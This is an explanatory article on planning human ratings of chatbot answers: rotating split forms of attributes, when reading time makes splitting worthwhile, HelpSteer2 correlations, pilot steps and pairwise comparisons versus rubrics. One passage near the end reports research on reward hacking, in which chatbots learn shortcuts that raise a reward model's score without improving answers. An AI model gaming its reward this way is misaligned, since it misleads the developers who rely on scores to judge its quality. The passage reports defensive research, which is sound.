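Suppose a developer wants ratings of chatbot answers on 14 attributes and can pay for 100 hours of raters' time. The attributes and times in this example are made up. The developer first puts the attributes into seven blocks of two.

| Block | Attributes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accuracy, politeness |
| 2 | Completeness, fairness |
| 3 | Clarity, harmlessness |
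| 4 | Relevance, respect for privacy |
| 5 | Organisation, honesty about uncertainty |
| 6 | Conciseness, warmth |
| 7 | Following instructions, originality |

Attributes that probably correlate strongly, such as accuracy and completeness, are in different blocks. The developer then builds seven forms with three blocks each.

| Form | 1st block | 2nd block | 3rd block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
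| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

As in PISA's 13 booklets, the blocks rotate so that every pair of blocks appears together on exactly one form. Two attributes in the same block appear together on three forms.

### Reading time as a fixed cost

If reading an answer takes 60 seconds and each rating takes 10, a form with all 14 attributes takes 60 + 140 = 200 seconds, and a split form with six takes 60 + 60 = 120 seconds.

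| In 100 hours | Full form | Split forms |
|---|---|---|
| Rating occasions | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Ratings of each attribute | 1,800 | 1,286 |
| Joint ratings of two attributes in different blocks | 1,800 | 429 |

The split forms have 57% fewer attributes but take only 40% less time, so the developer gets 18,000 ratings instead of 25,200. By the variance formula for the three-form design, the effective sample size for an attribute's average is

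1,286 / (1 − 4R²/7)

where R² is the share of the attribute's variance that the other attributes on a form predict. This reaches 1,800 when R² is 0.5. The formula is only an approximation here, because it assumes that the same predictors are on every form. An exact large-sample calculation for 14 equally correlated attributes puts the break-even point at a correlation of 0.58. Six attributes then predict 52% of the variance in another, so the approximation is close.

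The break-even point follows a simple rule. Let t be the reading time, F the time for all the ratings on a full form, and p the share of attributes on each short form. If every attribute appears equally often, the two designs are equally precise when

R² = t / (t + pF)

The right-hand side is the share of the time on a short form that raters spend reading, here 60 of 120 seconds. The table shows how the comparison changes with reading time.

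| Reading time | Ratings per attribute, full form | Ratings per attribute, split forms | Break-even R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2,571 | 2,571 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1,800 | 1,286 | 0.50 |
| 3 minutes | 1,125 | 643 | 0.75 |
| 5 minutes | 818 | 429 | 0.83 |

Work needed for only one attribute has the opposite effect. Suppose raters need three more minutes to check facts whenever accuracy is on the form. A full form then takes 380 seconds, while a split form takes 197 on average because only three of the seven split forms include accuracy. Reading now takes up 30% of the average time for a split form, so the break-even R² falls to 0.30.

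Splitting the form again reduces precision more for associations than for averages. A correlation of 0.3 between attributes in different blocks has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09 with the split forms and ±0.04 with the full form.

A developer who has to act on individual harmful answers should also add harmlessness to the four forms that lack it. This reduces the number of occasions only slightly, from 3,000 to about 2,860.

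### How long raters actually take

Measured times suggest that 60 seconds is realistic for short chatbot answers and too low for long ones. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each made one judgement of helpfulness or harmlessness on each of 100 items, taking 56 to 57 seconds per item on average. If the judgement took 10 seconds, reading took about 47, and the break-even R² for the seven forms would be 0.44. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people used rating scales and then chose between two written responses, which took 79 seconds per trial.

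Longer texts make splitting attributes across forms harder to justify, because reading takes up more of the raters' time. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people read pairs of 450-word stories and rated them on six dimensions, taking a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. At 240 words a minute, reading alone would take 3.75 minutes, or 72% of that time. Reading would take up an even larger share of a shorter form, so splitting the six dimensions would require an R² above 0.72. Individual median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, so timings from only two or three raters would be unreliable.

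In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) timed reading and rating separately. Their raters judged answers of three or four sentences on eight attributes. For most of the chatbots, the initial reading took longer than rating all four attributes of presentation, such as style and clarity. The illustration assumes that reading takes as long as six ratings, which is in the same range. Low scores took longer to give than high ones, partly because raters had to say what was wrong. The time a rating takes therefore depends on how good the chatbot is.

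### Seven raters for one answer

A developer who needs scores for individual answers can have seven raters judge the same answer, one on each form, so that every attribute gets three ratings. This takes 7 × 120 = 840 seconds. Three raters using the full form also provide three ratings per attribute, in 3 × 200 = 600 seconds. The extra 240 seconds are the time four more raters spend reading the answer. In 100 hours, the developer can score 428 answers with the seven forms, compared with 600 with the full form.

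In 840 seconds, full forms would provide 4.2 ratings per attribute. Short forms are therefore worth using only if they reduce the variance of the random error in a rating by at least 29%. None of the experiments on rating attributes together or separately shows how much less random error ratings would have with six attributes than with 14.

Using seven raters also reduces the error that rater severity adds to an answer's average across all attributes. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that error is about 0.29 points with three raters using the full form and 0.19 with seven using the split forms. But differences between attributes become less reliable. When the same three raters score both clarity and accuracy, their severity cancels out of the difference, provided it doesn't vary by attribute. With the split forms, only one rater scores both, and severity adds an error of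 about 0.33 points to the difference. A developer who wants each answer's profile of strengths and weaknesses would have to correct for severity or use the full form.

### The thresholds and HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2's published correlations show which of its five attributes might pass the threshold. The table also gives the correlations from the first HelpSteer, which had only one rater per response.

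| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | R² | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.73 | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.40 | 0.498 | 0.25 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.06 | 0.181 | 0.03 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.07 | 0.060 | 0.00 |

Splitting the form would not have been worth it with only five attributes. With the same assumed times, a form with three of the five would take 90 seconds instead of 110, and two thirds of that time would be spent reading. Only correctness and helpfulness clear a threshold of 0.67. Complexity and verbosity may predict each other better than helpfulness predicts either. Getting three ratings per attribute for every response would take five raters and 450 seconds, compared with 330 seconds for three raters who each complete the full form.

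The real reading time was probably longer than 60 seconds per response. Prompts averaged 713 characters and responses 1,493, and raters judged two responses to the same prompt in a row. At six characters per word and 240 words a minute, a response and half its prompt take about 77 seconds to read. If raters read the whole prompt again for each response, reading would take about 92 seconds.

HelpSteer2's correlations also probably overstate how well one person's ratings predict each other, because each final score combines three raters who largely agreed. Wang and colleagues report that agreement between raters was initially 0.47 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.34 for verbosity, 0.29 for complexity and 0.17 for coherence. If these figures are roughly the shares of variance that come from the response, more than half of the variance in a single rating comes from the rater. Ratings of other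 attributes can predict that part only if the rater's severity, mood or overall impression affects them too. An R² above 0.5 in a pilot with single ratings may therefore indicate halo.

### Whether correlated attributes need separate ratings

Splitting works best for attributes that predict each other well, which are also the ones a developer might simply drop. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for dropping them. Its reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes. Raters' preferences between two responses also correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. However, RewardBench doesn't measure whether a model can identify why a response is better.

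Even with a correlation of 0.943, predictions of correctness from helpfulness would typically be off by 0.42 points on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4. Some of that is noise, but some comes from responses that seem helpful but contain errors, which a developer most needs to find. The correlation could also change with the next chatbot. If a new one makes more errors but sounds more helpful, a developer who kept correctness on three of seven forms would notice, while one who dropped it would not.

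The high correlation may be partly due to the instructions. HelpSteer2's guidelines define correctness to include covering everything the prompt requires and completing the task, which are also part of being helpful. A narrower definition, limited to false or misleading statements, might make a separate rating more informative and would be worth trying before dropping the attribute or splitting the form.

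Coherence could also get fewer ratings, but for a different reason. Its average score was 3.64 out of 4, so most responses were near the top of the scale and raters could find few differences between them. A developer could have such an attribute rated on a small sample and collect more ratings if the average falls.

Separate attributes may also make a reward model harder to exploit through reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns shortcuts that raise its score without improving its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. With attribute ratings added to the reward model's training, the chatbots' measured quality rose along with their scores, while several other methods failed in at least one of two tests. Another reward model, rather than people, measured the quality, and the experiment doesn't show which attributes helped.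 It therefore supports having several attributes, but not necessarily both correctness and helpfulness.

### From pilot to analysis

A developer who still wants to split the form could proceed as follows, within the same 100 hours.

1. Run a pilot in which raters fill out 200 full forms, which takes 11 hours. Record when each rater makes the first rating, as a rough measure of reading time, and estimate the correlations. With 200 occasions, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.60. If the R² values are well below reading's share of the planned short form, the full form is better unless the pilot shows that raters get tired or careless.

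2. Choose the blocks, using the pilot's correlations. Attributes that need the same work, such as checking facts, can share a block even if they correlate strongly.

3. Assign forms and raters at random. For every seven answers from a chatbot, the software can shuffle the seven forms and use each once, which keeps the mix of forms the same for every chatbot. Each rater should also work through all seven forms and judge answers from every chatbot. Some answers need several raters, so that the analyst can compare raters' severity.

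4. Keep a comparison subsample. If 300 answers get a full form as well as a split form, the extra ratings take 17 hours. Each attribute then has both kinds of rating on about 129 answers. If the differences between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, this gives an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.25 points.

5. Simulate the design before launch. The developer generates artificial ratings with the pilot's averages, correlations and rater differences, deletes those that the split forms would not collect, and runs the planned analysis several hundred times. This shows whether the software finds a solution and whether the confidence intervals contain the true values as often as they should. The simulation should include skipped questions and the loss of some raters.

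6. Analyse the ratings with a model that includes the items and the raters. For each attribute, a simple version is

rating = chatbot's average + item's deviation + rater's deviation + noise

The model allows an item's deviations on different attributes to correlate, so accuracy ratings can help estimate completeness. Without the item term, the analysis would treat several ratings of one answer as ratings of different answers.

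After the pilot and the subsample, 72 hours remain, enough for about 2,170 split occasions. If the instructions don't change after the pilot, the pilot forms also count towards the results. Two attributes in different blocks then have about 810 joint ratings, nearly twice as many as with split forms alone, although 300 answers contribute two occasions each.

Differences in rater severity can affect the standard error more than the choice of forms does. If 20 raters share the work and their severity has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, severity alone gives a chatbot's average a standard error of 0.11 points, however many answers they rate. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, reducing the number of ratings from 1,800 to 1,286 raises the rest of the standard error only from 0.024 to 0.028. Severity largely cancels out in comparisons between chatbots with the same raters,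 but a developer who wants to report an absolute score should recruit more raters before refining the forms.

### Whether one overall comparison would be cheaper

People could read two answers and say which is better instead of rating attributes. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026) makes a strong case for this. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers evaluated them. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric or compared them in pairs. Each rubric listed 2 to 26 criteria that experts had written for that task.

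| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,539 | 1,530 |
| Median time for each | 4.74 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Rank correlation with the intended quality | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Neighbouring quality levels in the right order | 57% | 88% |

Guessing would put neighbouring levels in the right order 50% of the time, so the rubrics hardly detected the intended differences. Comparisons did much better and took less than half as long. They also did better than the rubrics when GPT-5.4 was the judge (0.421 compared with −0.250).

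The test probably favoured comparisons. The researchers asked Claude to raise or lower six qualities together, including depth, precision and nuance, so the best answer was meant to be best on all six. They acknowledge that rubrics might do better on answers with mixed strengths, and that lawyers may have recognised the better answers by their style. The rubrics also mostly gave points for specific content, which an answer can include without much depth. Rating depth directly on a scale, as the 14-attribute design would, might have worked better, but the study didn't test this.

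Even so, a developer who only wants to know which of two chatbots is better overall should probably use comparisons. *JUDGMENTBENCH* recommends them as the default, with rubrics for cases that need a diagnosis. A single verdict can't show that a new chatbot is more polite but less accurate.

Comparisons also don't always save as much time as they did for the lawyers. For image captions, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no clear advantage in speed, because people had to read twice as much. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that people took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and 455 seconds, only 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list.

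A language model used the detailed feedback to rewrite the passages that people disliked, and human judges preferred a chatbot trained on the revisions to one trained on plain comparisons. The chatbot trained on comparisons did not have a preliminary round of training on the improved responses, which may explain part of the difference.

In the illustration, a rater spends two minutes reading both answers and 10 seconds on each choice, so one overall comparison takes 130 seconds. Comparing the same two answers on six attributes takes 180 seconds, and comparing them on all 14 takes 260. The developer can therefore get 14 separate judgements in twice the time of one, because the rater reads the answers only once.

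The developer can also ask for both attribute ratings and an overall choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had raters score two responses on five attributes and then choose between them. On split forms, the attributes a rater has just judged could influence the overall choice, so the choice would depend on which form the rater received. Asking for the overall choice first avoids this, but raters may then adjust their attribute ratings to match it.
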